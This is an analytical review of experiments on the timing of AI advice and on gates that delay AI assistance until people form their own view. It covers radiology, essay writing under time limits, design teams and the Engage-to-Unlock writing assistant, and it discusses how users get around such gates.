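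*AI Watchdog* summarises the experiment in one sentence, which omits what the three designs were, how large an effect the experiment could have detected, and whether the 373 participants were clinicians or members of the public. The result is a reason not to assume that forcing works on every kind of error, but by itself it is weak evidence about professionals.

A natural explanation is that people were biased before they saw the advice. Judging first protects a person's answer from the AI's influence, so it can help only if that answer was better than the AI's. If a doctor already thinks patients from one group are more dangerous, writing down a first answer preserves the prejudice, and an AI with the same bias then appears to confirm it.

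An earlier experiment on a similar problem gives some reason to doubt this. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI advised them, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, so in that task people's own judgments were worth protecting.

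If the participants in the later experiment were also unbiased on their own, forcing should have had a good chance of helping. Green and Chen's results also suggest this, since having people judge first greatly reduced the difference in how strongly they followed an algorithm for black and white defendants. People may have formed a fair first opinion and then abandoned it, as those who judged criminal cases first did when they saw a wrong rating. Comparing the first and final answers in each forcing design would show whether this happened.

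Changing the wording of the advice worked better in the 2022 experiment. Some people saw a descriptive flag, which says something about the case but doesn't tell them what to do. They kept their original, unbiased pattern of decisions even though the flags came from the same kind of biased AI. Flags may encourage thought without a delay because people have to work out the implications themselves. Nobody has shown in a direct comparison that flags work better than forcing, and people who can disregard a biased flag may also disregard an accurate one.

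### Why timing may help professionals less

One explanation for weaker effects is that experts make fewer mistakes to begin with, so advice has less to correct. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study in Singapore, the share of cancers found rose 4.7 percentage points for junior residents when they used AI, 8.7 for senior residents and two for consultants, though the consultants' gain could be due to chance.

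Inexperienced readers also changed the most in the aneurysm study in which AI saved time. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% and their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the fall was not statistically significant. If AI changes beginners' answers more, when they see its answer should matter more too. A hospital might reasonably ask trainees to judge first and let consultants choose the order, but this is only a guess because these studies did not test different orders.

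Expertise doesn't prevent anchoring. The biased recommendations swayed clinicians as well as non-experts, and the veterinary radiologists accepted more of the AI's flags when they saw them before making their own judgment. Experience may make people more attached to an answer once they have given it. Most people give their own opinion too much weight, and experts have more reason than most to trust theirs. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the more experienced radiologists asked for second opinions less often.

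Workload probably reduces the benefit further, because second reading requires more effort just when a radiologist could move on to the next patient. The veterinary radiologists gave the AI's answers little attention even with no queue of cases waiting, and people with a backlog would presumably give them less. In the diagnostic trials without AI, telling doctors to take more time did not make them more accurate, so a longer second reading may not help unless doctors have something specific to do during it.

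More demanding interruptions may also be less effective. *AI Watchdog* tested warnings on 150 people whose chatbots made manipulative recommendations. People followed 72% of these recommendations without warnings, 54% with a well-timed warning, and 63% when they also had to write a response to the warning. The 63% figure was not significantly different from either of the others. The participants were not clinicians, but the result gives no reason to think that busy doctors would benefit from having to write more.

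The most important explanation may be that good medical AI is usually right, which by the break-even rule leaves a protective design little room to improve accuracy. People also learn from experience that checking rarely helps.

But an AI that is usually right can still be much less reliable for one kind of advice than for another. Fogliato and colleagues report enough data to calculate how reliable the veterinary AI was when it flagged a finding and when it did not.

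| AI's answer | Share of all findings | How often it was right | Fall in overreliance needed for each point of underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as present | 11% | 52% | 1.1 points |
| Not flagged | 89% | About 98.6% | About 70 points |

Almost half of the AI's flags were wrong, so a design that made radiologists even slightly better at rejecting false flags could improve accuracy, even though the AI was 94% accurate overall. When the AI flagged nothing, doubting it was nearly always a mistake. A single timing rule treats both kinds of advice alike, although only the flags call for much scepticism.

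The radiologists' own errors support the same conclusion. Radiologists marked as present 7% or 8% of the findings that the AI had not flagged, but by the panel's standard only about 1.4% were present. These false alarms made up roughly half or more of each group's errors, and shielding the radiologists from the AI's flags would not have prevented them. A second look at findings that the radiologist had marked and the AI had not might have prevented more errors, if the radiologist was willing to reconsider.

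## Chatbot access early or late in a timed decision task

The veterinary radiologists who judged first had finished their diagnoses when the AI's answers arrived, and they made little use of them. In longer work, people can question a chatbot while they read, while they write or once they have a draft, and a designer can choose when to make it available. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied both the timing of chatbot access and the time allowed for the task, with 393 people in the United States recruited online.

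Participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the water supply and offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and freed it from future liability. Each person wrote an essay explaining whether the city should accept the offer, based only on a set of seven documents. These included a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. The documents differed in relevance, trustworthiness and the side they favoured.

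People had either 10 or 30 minutes. Participants in a pilot study without a time limit took 20 minutes on average. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could answer questions about the seven documents but had no internet access. It was available for the first third of the time, throughout, for the last third or never, and people knew in advance whether and when they would have it. Late access therefore lasted a little over three minutes out of 10, or 10 out of 30.

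### Essays written in 10 or 30 minutes

An essay earned one point for each valid argument it made from a list prepared in advance, one for each reference to a document and one for each comment on how trustworthy a source was. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. Accepting or rejecting the offer did not affect the score. A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers scored 100 of them by hand as a check. The two sets of scores agreed 94.7% of the time on whether an essay contained a particular argument.

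| Average essay score | Early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Gain from the extra time | 0.71 | 1.22 | 3.91 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people did best if they had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, the averages were higher for people who had started alone. There is strong evidence that the effect of the chatbot's timing depends on how long people have (p < 0.001 for the interaction).

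The evidence for differences between particular pairs of groups is weaker. With 10 minutes, late access was significantly worse than early or continuous access. But early and continuous access were not significantly better than having no chatbot, and late access was not significantly worse.

With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. The largest gap was 1.26 points, and judging by the standard errors, a gap had to be about 1.5 points to be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The experiment therefore does not establish that late access beats early access. Claire Fu, in an article for the University of Chicago's computer science department, writes that people with late or no access scored better when they had enough time, which is true of the average scores.

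Comparing everyone who started with the chatbot to everyone who started alone gives a clearer result. In the 30-minute groups, people who started alone scored about 1.2 points higher, with a standard error of about 0.4, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Zhi and colleagues do not report this test, however. Half of the people who started alone never had a chatbot, so the comparison is better evidence against starting with one than for adding one later.

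When people had 30 minutes for the task, those who could use the chatbot only in the last ten scored about as well on the essay as those who never had it.

Part of the low score for late access with 10 minutes may reflect rushed writing more than poor reasoning. Those essays averaged 2.58 valid arguments but scored only 1.86, so the penalties outweighed the points for using sources well. Early-access essays averaged 3.72 valid arguments and scored 3.80. The difference in arguments therefore accounts for about 1.1 points of the 1.9-point gap, and references, comments on sources and penalties account for the rest.

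### One-sided essays and memory for the documents

Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it. This difference depends on how much a person writes, because an essay with two arguments cannot score more than two. The number of arguments for the less favoured side is easier to interpret. If an essay has n arguments and the two sides differ by d, the less favoured side has (n − d)/2.

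| People with 30 minutes | Early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| One-sidedness | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Arguments for the weaker side (calculated) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Documents recalled, out of 7 | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

People with late access wrote significantly less one-sided essays than people without a chatbot, although they gave about as many arguments. They made roughly one argument per essay for the weaker side, compared with about one for every two essays among people without a chatbot. People with continuous access also wrote significantly less one-sided essays, but mostly because they gave fewer arguments.

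This improvement came from a minority of the late-access group. Zhi and colleagues compared each person's finished essay with their draft from just before the chatbot became available, and found that 15 of the 48 people had become less one-sided. Eight of these had argued only against the offer and then added about two arguments for it, all of which the chatbot had also given. Those eight alone could account for more than half of the group's advantage in arguments for the weaker side.

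One participant asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the money and received a list of pros and cons. The finished essay had a new passage about financial relief and a clear end to the dispute, worded much like the chatbot's answer. The participant may have taken a neglected point seriously or pasted in the other side's case without thinking about it, and either would count as balance in the scoring.

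After the essay, people summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory. With 10 minutes, all four groups remembered about two of the seven. With 30 minutes, people without a chatbot remembered three, significantly more than those with continuous access. Early access also seemed to weaken memory, but this result was not significant (p < 0.1). The late-access group's recall was in between and didn't differ significantly from any other group's.

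People with continuous access were also worse at judging which documents to trust. With 30 minutes, they rated the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for people without a chatbot. The timing of access had little effect on how well people understood the facts in the documents. It also had no significant effect on how highly they rated their own critical thinking, so people who did worse because they started with the chatbot probably didn't notice.

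### Less reading and fewer new arguments

Few people handed the whole task to the chatbot. No more than 15% of any group pasted chatbot text into their essays, and those who had access from the start mostly said they used it to summarise documents or clarify points. Even so, they went back to the documents less. With 30 minutes, people with continuous access opened an average of 2.4 different documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without a chatbot.

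Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments each person made that had not appeared in the chatbot's answers. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 added 0.28 such arguments with early access and 0.07 with continuous access, but 1.80 with late access and 2.10 with no chatbot. They conclude that early access anchored people to their first ideas.

The measure exaggerates the effect because an argument stops counting as the person's own once the chatbot has mentioned it, even if the person would have thought of it anyway. People who never used a chatbot could not lose credit this way, while those with continuous access for 30 minutes saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in the chatbot's answers, which left them fewer to find for themselves.

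The total number of arguments does not have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion. People with continuous access used 4.4 arguments, although the chatbot had given them 6.7. If they had used all of them, they would have exceeded every group's average. They seem to have stopped looking, or stopped writing, sooner than people who had worked through the documents themselves. This could be anchoring, but it also fits the cost-benefit account, since a person with a decent set of points and no reward for a better essay has little reason to keep reading.

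Comparing the early and late groups is the best test of order, because both had the chatbot for a third of the time and worked alone for the rest. With 30 minutes, each group worked alone for 20 minutes, the early group after using the chatbot and the late group before. The early group still averaged fewer arguments and a lower score, although neither difference was significant.

### Time before the advice and time after it

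A delay can help only if people have time to form a view before the advice arrives and to use it afterwards. The late group with 10 minutes had little time for either. The chatbot appeared less than seven minutes into a task that usually takes 20, when many people must still have been reading or starting to write. They then had about three minutes to ask a question, read the answer and revise the essay. They added only 0.68 arguments in that time, and 38% said they had made little or no use of the chatbot.

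When people had 30 minutes, they got access to the chatbot after 20, by which time a typical person could have finished a draft. They then most commonly used it to check or confirm arguments they had already formed.

The experiment shortened both periods together, so it can't show which shortage caused the harm. A test could give some people 7 minutes before the chatbot appears and 10 afterwards, and others 20 minutes before and 3 afterwards. Poor results would be due to too little time to think in the first group and too little time to revise in the second.

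The results at the two time limits also give a very rough idea of how long a task must be for late access to work better than early access. Late access was 1.94 points worse at 10 minutes and 1.26 points better at 30. If the difference changed steadily, it would reach zero at about 22 minutes, slightly longer than people took without a limit. The true figure could be quite different, since the 30-minute difference is uncertain and nobody tested the times in between.

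How a delay hurts performance also depends on whether the deadline is strict. In the alien puzzles, people could run past the suggested time, so making their own judgment first under time pressure mainly slowed them down. In the essay task, the screen moved on when time ran out, and a badly timed delay led to a worse essay.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask how much time users have, then help immediately if time is short and otherwise encourage them to work independently. But users who wanted a quick answer could claim to be in a hurry. Another suggestion is that a university's chatbot could offer only basic guidance at first and unlock more help as a deadline approaches. This would give students who start late the immediate help that seemed to work best under time pressure, but it would also give other students a reason to delay.

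They also suggest slowing the chatbot's replies to give people time to think. Their experiment provides little support for this, because the delay that worked lasted 20 minutes and people had a full set of documents to work on. A slower reply adds seconds, and very few people in the chatbot experiment by Tan and colleagues described using such a pause to think.

### Design teams that got help too late

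Late help may not be useful even when people have more time. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three students in China to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review. Depending on their group, teams had a chatbot in the first stage, in the second, throughout or not at all. A fifth group had it in the first stage with a warning not to rely on it too much.

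Experts gave the early teams an average creativity rating of 4.88, the late teams 4.52 and the teams without AI 4.39. The early teams scored significantly higher than the late teams, whose ratings were not significantly higher than those of the teams without AI. Teams with access throughout did as well as the early teams.

The late teams got the chatbot with 25 minutes left, when they were already at the point of choosing among their ideas. They had about four ideas to choose from, while teams that had the chatbot from the start had about 20. The late teams then used 29% of their second-stage questions to ask for new ideas, compared with 11% for the early teams. The delay did not protect the late teams' independent work, because they discarded most of it, and only 5% of the text they submitted came from before they had the chatbot.

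The results probably differ from those of the 30-minute essays because the chatbot had something different to offer in each task. Every valid argument about the water settlement was in documents that people could read, so early help replaced useful reading. The design teams had nothing to read, and a longer list of ideas gave them more to choose from. Late advice may work well for checking a finished argument but badly for generating options after people have narrowed their choice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the stage from that of elapsed time. The chatbot's instructions also changed between stages, from suggesting ideas to refining them.

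Their results also give a reason for caution about using AI to grade such work. When ten language models rated the same designs, their ratings showed the benefit of having a chatbot but no difference between early and late access. The grader in the essay experiment had to check only for arguments on a list, which is easier, so it was less likely to miss the effect, but it could not identify a good argument that wasn't on the list.

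### A trial with correct and incorrect solutions

The essay experiment did not measure overreliance, because the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers. In their own testing, they found no case of it misrepresenting a document. People with continuous access recalled less, which suggests that they might be less likely to spot an error, but the researchers did not test this. The results also come from one scenario and one model, GPT-4o, with online participants who had nothing at stake in the town's water. According to Fu, Zhi hopes to study higher-stakes decisions next, such as recruiters using AI to decide whom to hire.

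A trial in schools could provide the missing measure. Kubilay and Mumcu (2026), in *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving*, registered a plan to give about 2,500 students aged 16 to 18 a problem, with payment or another reward for doing well. Students in four groups would be able to request an AI solution, either immediately or only after a delay, and the solution would be either correct or incorrect. A fifth group would have no AI. All the students would then solve a second problem without help, to test whether the first experience affected how well they worked alone.

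The trial was due to end on 26 June 2026, but Kubilay and Mumcu do not seem to have published any results by early December.

Because the plan separates correct from incorrect AI solutions, it can show whether a delay makes students less likely to accept incorrect solutions and whether it also makes them less likely to accept correct ones. Kubilay and Mumcu also intend to record whether students enter an answer before seeing the AI's and whether they change it afterwards, which could show whether students use the delay to think or just wait for the solution.

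With about 500 students per group, the trial should reliably detect differences of 8.8 percentage points or more in the share of correct answers. That is enough to find a large fall in overreliance, but the trial could miss a much smaller rise in underreliance. By the break-even rule, that smaller rise would cancel the benefit if the AI were usually right. All students have a fixed time limit, so the trial can't test whether a delay that fails in a short task would work in a longer one.

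## A writing assistant that unlocks after the writer takes a position

In the water settlement experiment, people got the chatbot at a set time, whether or not they had formed a view. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a rule they call Engage-to-Unlock, under which the assistant generates text only once the writer's own draft contains a position and a reason for it.

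They asked 398 people to write at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of two sources in favour and two against. The assistant, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had two modes. In tutoring mode it asked questions and pointed people to the sources, but its instructions forbade it from suggesting arguments or wording. In generation mode it could supply ideas and write passages like an ordinary chatbot. People in the Engage-to-Unlock group started with the tutor, and the second mode unlocked in steps:

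1. A classifier built on a language model checked the draft for a position and for at least one argument supporting it.
2. Each complete element added 50% to a progress ring on the screen, and an incomplete one added 25%.
3. At 100%, a banner announced that text generation was available.
4. The tutor stayed on until the writer chose to switch.

Someone who had written only that the four-day week is a good idea would be at 50%. Adding that it gives employees more time to sleep could take the ring to 100%.

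Su and colleagues tested the classifier on 30 essays already labeled for seven kinds of element, such as claims and rebuttals. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of elements it found, was 91.5%. The score was 83.6% when all seven kinds counted equally, so the classifier was presumably less reliable on the rarer kinds.

How early text generation unlocked is less clear. The rule as described has no minimum length, but the paper's log of one session records the unlock after 29 minutes, when the essay "reached 200 words". If everyone had to write that much, text generation became available only when the essay was already long enough to submit.

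### The same delay without the same engagement

Such a gate might change how people work because they have to form a view, or just because they have to wait. To separate these explanations, Su and colleagues added a time-matched group and paired each member with someone from the Engage-to-Unlock group. If the Engage-to-Unlock writer unlocked text generation after 12 minutes, their partner was due to get it after 12 minutes too, however little the partner had written. Both groups had the tutor from the start, so a difference between them should come from tying access to the writer's own draft.

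The delays made writers wait without ensuring that they engaged with the task. Of the 60 time-matched writers who got text generation before submitting, 38 had not met the gate's conditions, and 16 of those had written nothing.

The comparison has some serious weaknesses, though. Su and colleagues randomly assigned people to the other three groups but recruited the time-matched group later, so its members may have differed in ways nobody measured. Of its 94 members, 34 never got text generation while writing, compared with nine of 107 in the Engage-to-Unlock group. Twelve of the 34 finished before it was due, eight had a partner who never unlocked it, and a timer fault blocked it for the other 14. The time-matched writers' progress ring also replayed their partner's progress, so some may have watched it fill up while their own page was empty.

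### More time on the essay, less on checking

After the essay, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Four passages were sound, and the other four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it didn't support.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
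| Total minutes | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Prompts sent | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay matching AI text | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Flawed passages spotted (calculated) | 45% | 49% | 49% | 53% |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot group, people in the Engage-to-Unlock group spent 4.8 minutes longer writing and 4.8 minutes less judging the passages. Both differences were significant, but total time did not differ significantly among the four groups. The Engage-to-Unlock group also reported putting more effort into the essay (5.15 against 4.47 out of 7), but their ratings of frustration, time pressure and disruption to their writing were not significantly different. The lock therefore seems to have shifted effort towards the start of the task.

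That trade-off is worthwhile only if there is something to check afterwards. A person who just needs an essay would spend about 20% longer on it and would not recover that time later. Participants could exceed the suggested 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how the gate would work under a short, strict deadline. Late chatbot access did badly under that kind of deadline in the water-settlement essays.

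The gate did not make people noticeably better at spotting bad AI text. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, and people missed about half of the flaws whether they used the gate or an ordinary chatbot. When people in the Engage-to-Unlock group spotted a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, significantly more often than the ordinary chatbot group (78%). But the share of all flaws that people both spotted and correctly identified did not differ significantly between the two groups (44% and 38%). Su and colleagues emphasise that the Engage-to-Unlock group had the highest accuracy per minute, but because accuracy was roughly equal across groups, this mostly repeats the finding that they were faster.

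Su and colleagues suggest that these participants were faster because they had already worked through the subject for themselves. But the people without AI wrote every word themselves and still took 21 minutes over the passages, which counts against this explanation. They may have learned less, though, because they had no tutor and spent less time writing. People may also have had a rough time limit in mind for a session that paid a flat $30, and hurried the second task if the first had taken longer. The time-matched group is some evidence against that, because its members spent just as long writing but took 2.9 minutes longer over the passages.

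The Engage-to-Unlock and time-matched groups differed in that respect and in the number of prompts, but not significantly in writing time, effort, use of AI text or accuracy. Much of the difference between the gate and an ordinary chatbot may therefore have come from the tutor or the delay. A group with both the tutor and text generation from the start would show how much the tutor contributed.

The extra prompts are not strong evidence of deeper thought either. About 81% of them went to the tutor, which tended to answer a question with another question and so needed more turns. For example, when one participant asked which working-week strategy was best, the tutor asked what approaches the sources described instead of answering. Participants in the Engage-to-Unlock group sent an average of only about 1.5 prompts in generation mode, and fewer than half of those who unlocked that mode used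 it.

Essays from the Engage-to-Unlock group contained significantly fewer counterclaims than those from the ordinary chatbot group. This suggests a flaw in the rule, since asking writers for a position and a supporting argument may encourage them to settle on one side before considering the other. The tutor could not correct this because it was instructed not to ask for a counterargument that the writer had not already raised. Requiring a counterclaim before the unlock might help, but it would lengthen the wait.

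### Three ideas before the AI's

A simpler approach is to unlock the assistant once the writer has contributed a set number of ideas. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, for example that urine does not soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to save three ideas of their own.

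| | AI from the start | AI after three ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Sense of ownership (out of 7) | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Confidence in own creativity (out of 7) | 4.63 | 5.30 |

People who started alone produced more original ideas, meaning their wording overlapped less with the AI's. They also felt more strongly that the result was their own work and were more confident in their creativity. These differences were significant, but the groups did not differ significantly in the number of ideas (p = 0.063) or in how varied the ideas were.

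The lower overlap is partly a result of the study's design. People in the second group wrote at least three of their ideas, on average more than half, before seeing anything from the AI, so those ideas could hardly have copied it. The score may also depend on how many suggestions people requested. As Qin and colleagues describe it, an idea's score is the square root of the sum of its squared overlaps with each of the AI's suggestions. An idea with an overlap of 0.3 with each of four suggestions would score 0.6, but with nine suggestions it would score 0.9. Someone who asked for more suggestions could therefore seem less original without having copied any of them more closely.

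No one rated the quality of the ideas, and participants did not have to worry about whether their ideas were true. The study is therefore better evidence that a gate helps people keep their own ideas than that those ideas are worth keeping. The Chinese design teams, which had a chatbot only after the first stage, discarded most of their early work.

Su and colleagues found no significant effect on ownership. They asked whether people would be comfortable publishing the essay under their own name, whereas Qin and colleagues asked whether people felt like its author. A person might be comfortable publishing a text they don't feel they wrote.

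### Questions about an AI's plan

A gate can also come after the AI's work, before the person decides whether to accept it. The plan-review experiment by Ghosh and colleagues used five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

| Group | People | What they did before a final judgment |
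|---|---|---|
| No questions | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose at least one step and said what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions questions, then the what-if questions |

People rated how ready the plan and the resulting draft were before and after this step, then wrote feedback on them. Ghosh and colleagues counted feedback as overreliance if it accepted work that contained an error.

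Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions questions and highest with the what-if questions. Only the difference between these two was significant, so neither kind differed significantly from having no questions. The paper concludes that questions about assumptions reduce overreliance most effectively, but the result could equally mean that the what-if questions increased it, perhaps by drawing attention to one step when the mistake was in another.

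A further analysis, which adjusted for the task and for people's traits, seems to contradict the conclusion. It reports accuracy of 33% with the assumptions questions, 52% with none and 58% with what-if. These figures are probably rates of mistakes instead. Read as accuracy, they put the four groups in the opposite order to the raw results and imply that people did better on the tasks with planted errors, where the raw results show them doing worse. If they are rates of mistakes, people did better with the assumptions questions than with no questions, but the paper gives two very different p-values for that comparison: 0.002, and 0.33 after a correction for multiple comparisons.

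Ghosh and colleagues took a changed readiness rating as a sign that people had reconsidered how much to trust the AI, though a changed rating is not necessarily a better one. People changed their ratings most often after the assumptions questions. The difference from having no questions was statistically significant before adjustment but not after.

The questions did not significantly raise overall workload. People found answering both sets more mentally demanding than the assumptions questions alone, but also more helpful than either set alone. Helpfulness ratings for the what-if questions and the assumptions questions did not differ significantly, although according to the paper's summary, people found the what-if questions more helpful.

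In separate interviews, 12 people worked with the assumptions questions, with the what-if questions and without questions. Six preferred the assumptions questions, four preferred the what-if questions and one preferred no questions. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. The assumptions questions led them back to a step in the plan that seemed to depend on the AI having information that wasn't in the source material. Another participant said the what-if questions interrupted their thinking.

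### Getting through a gate without thinking

Software can check only what people type or click, and they can often do either without much thought. Qin and colleagues' gate opened once the writer had saved three ideas, so three careless ones would presumably have been enough, much as a placeholder answer could get someone past a design that asks for their own judgment first.

Some developers have met this problem in their own tools. Bi, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Prober.ai*, describe a program that questions students about weak points in an essay and offers suggestions only after they have written a defence. In an early version, typing a single character was enough. The current version rejects stock non-answers such as "not sure" and checks the defence for

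- at least 18 words,
- a word that signals reasoning, such as "because", and
- vocabulary that overlaps with the question.

A student could probably still pass these checks with "The evidence about sleep supports a later school start because sleep is evidence that supports a later start to school." A language model then runs a second check and might reject this answer as circular. But after two failed attempts, the program gives a hint to anyone who writes at least ten words that aren't filler. This helps students who are stuck, but it also lets through those who have learned to try three times. Bi and colleagues built the program to record these exchanges for classroom research, which could show how often students use this workaround.

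Chen and Gero (2026) ran into similar workarounds in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. One of their designs required prompts of at least 20 words, but they found during development that people could easily get round the limit, so they blocked repeated text. Another design showed the chatbot's answer for only 15 seconds at a time, and they had to disable copying so that people couldn't paste the answer elsewhere and read it at leisure.

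Chen and Gero then tested six designs on 24 people doing short writing tasks. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six increased workload, time taken and people's sense of ownership. But some of the extra effort went into satisfying the rule or managing the interface, which didn't improve the writing. More effort or time is therefore poor evidence that a gate has made people think. Chen and Gero had also considered long waits but dropped them as out of proportion to a short chat. A wait with no task attached doesn't ensure that people think either.

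One of their designs asks people to draft their own answer to a prompt before the chatbot replies, and the chatbot then comments on the draft and builds on it. People have a better reason to be sincere with this design than with Engage-to-Unlock, where a careless argument opens the same generator as a careful one, because a careless draft gets less useful comments.

Most of the Engage-to-Unlock group in Su and colleagues' experiment don't seem to have been writing just to unlock text generation. They could easily have opened the gate by copying a claim from the source summaries, but only 12% pasted anything from the sources into their essays, compared with 15% of the people without AI, who had no gate to open. The group also made little use of text generation after it unlocked. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people answered assumptions questions about more than one step on average,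 although one was enough. However, they could earn a bonus for good feedback, and people at work might not have that incentive.

The easiest way around a gate is to use another chatbot. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, told 54 online participants not to use outside language models, then excluded seven (13%) whose pasted text and completion times suggested that they had. Others may have retyped AI text undetected. The paper also cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers use language models when a job involves producing text. The study's participants had no gate to avoid, and a gate would give people another reason to use an outside model.

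Su and colleagues made it harder to switch to another AI tool by blocking copying between the study page and other windows. Few employers or universities could do the same on every device, so impatient users may just leave a product with a gate for one without. The people most inclined to accept AI text unread are presumably the most likely to leave. A study that looked only at those who stayed would therefore make the gate seem more effective than it was.

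None of these experiments seems to have measured how often people unlock the assistant with a position they don't hold. Keystroke records could help by showing whether that position remains in the finished essay. A writer who drops it as soon as text generation becomes available may have written it only to pass the classifier, but a writer who changed their mind would leave the same record.
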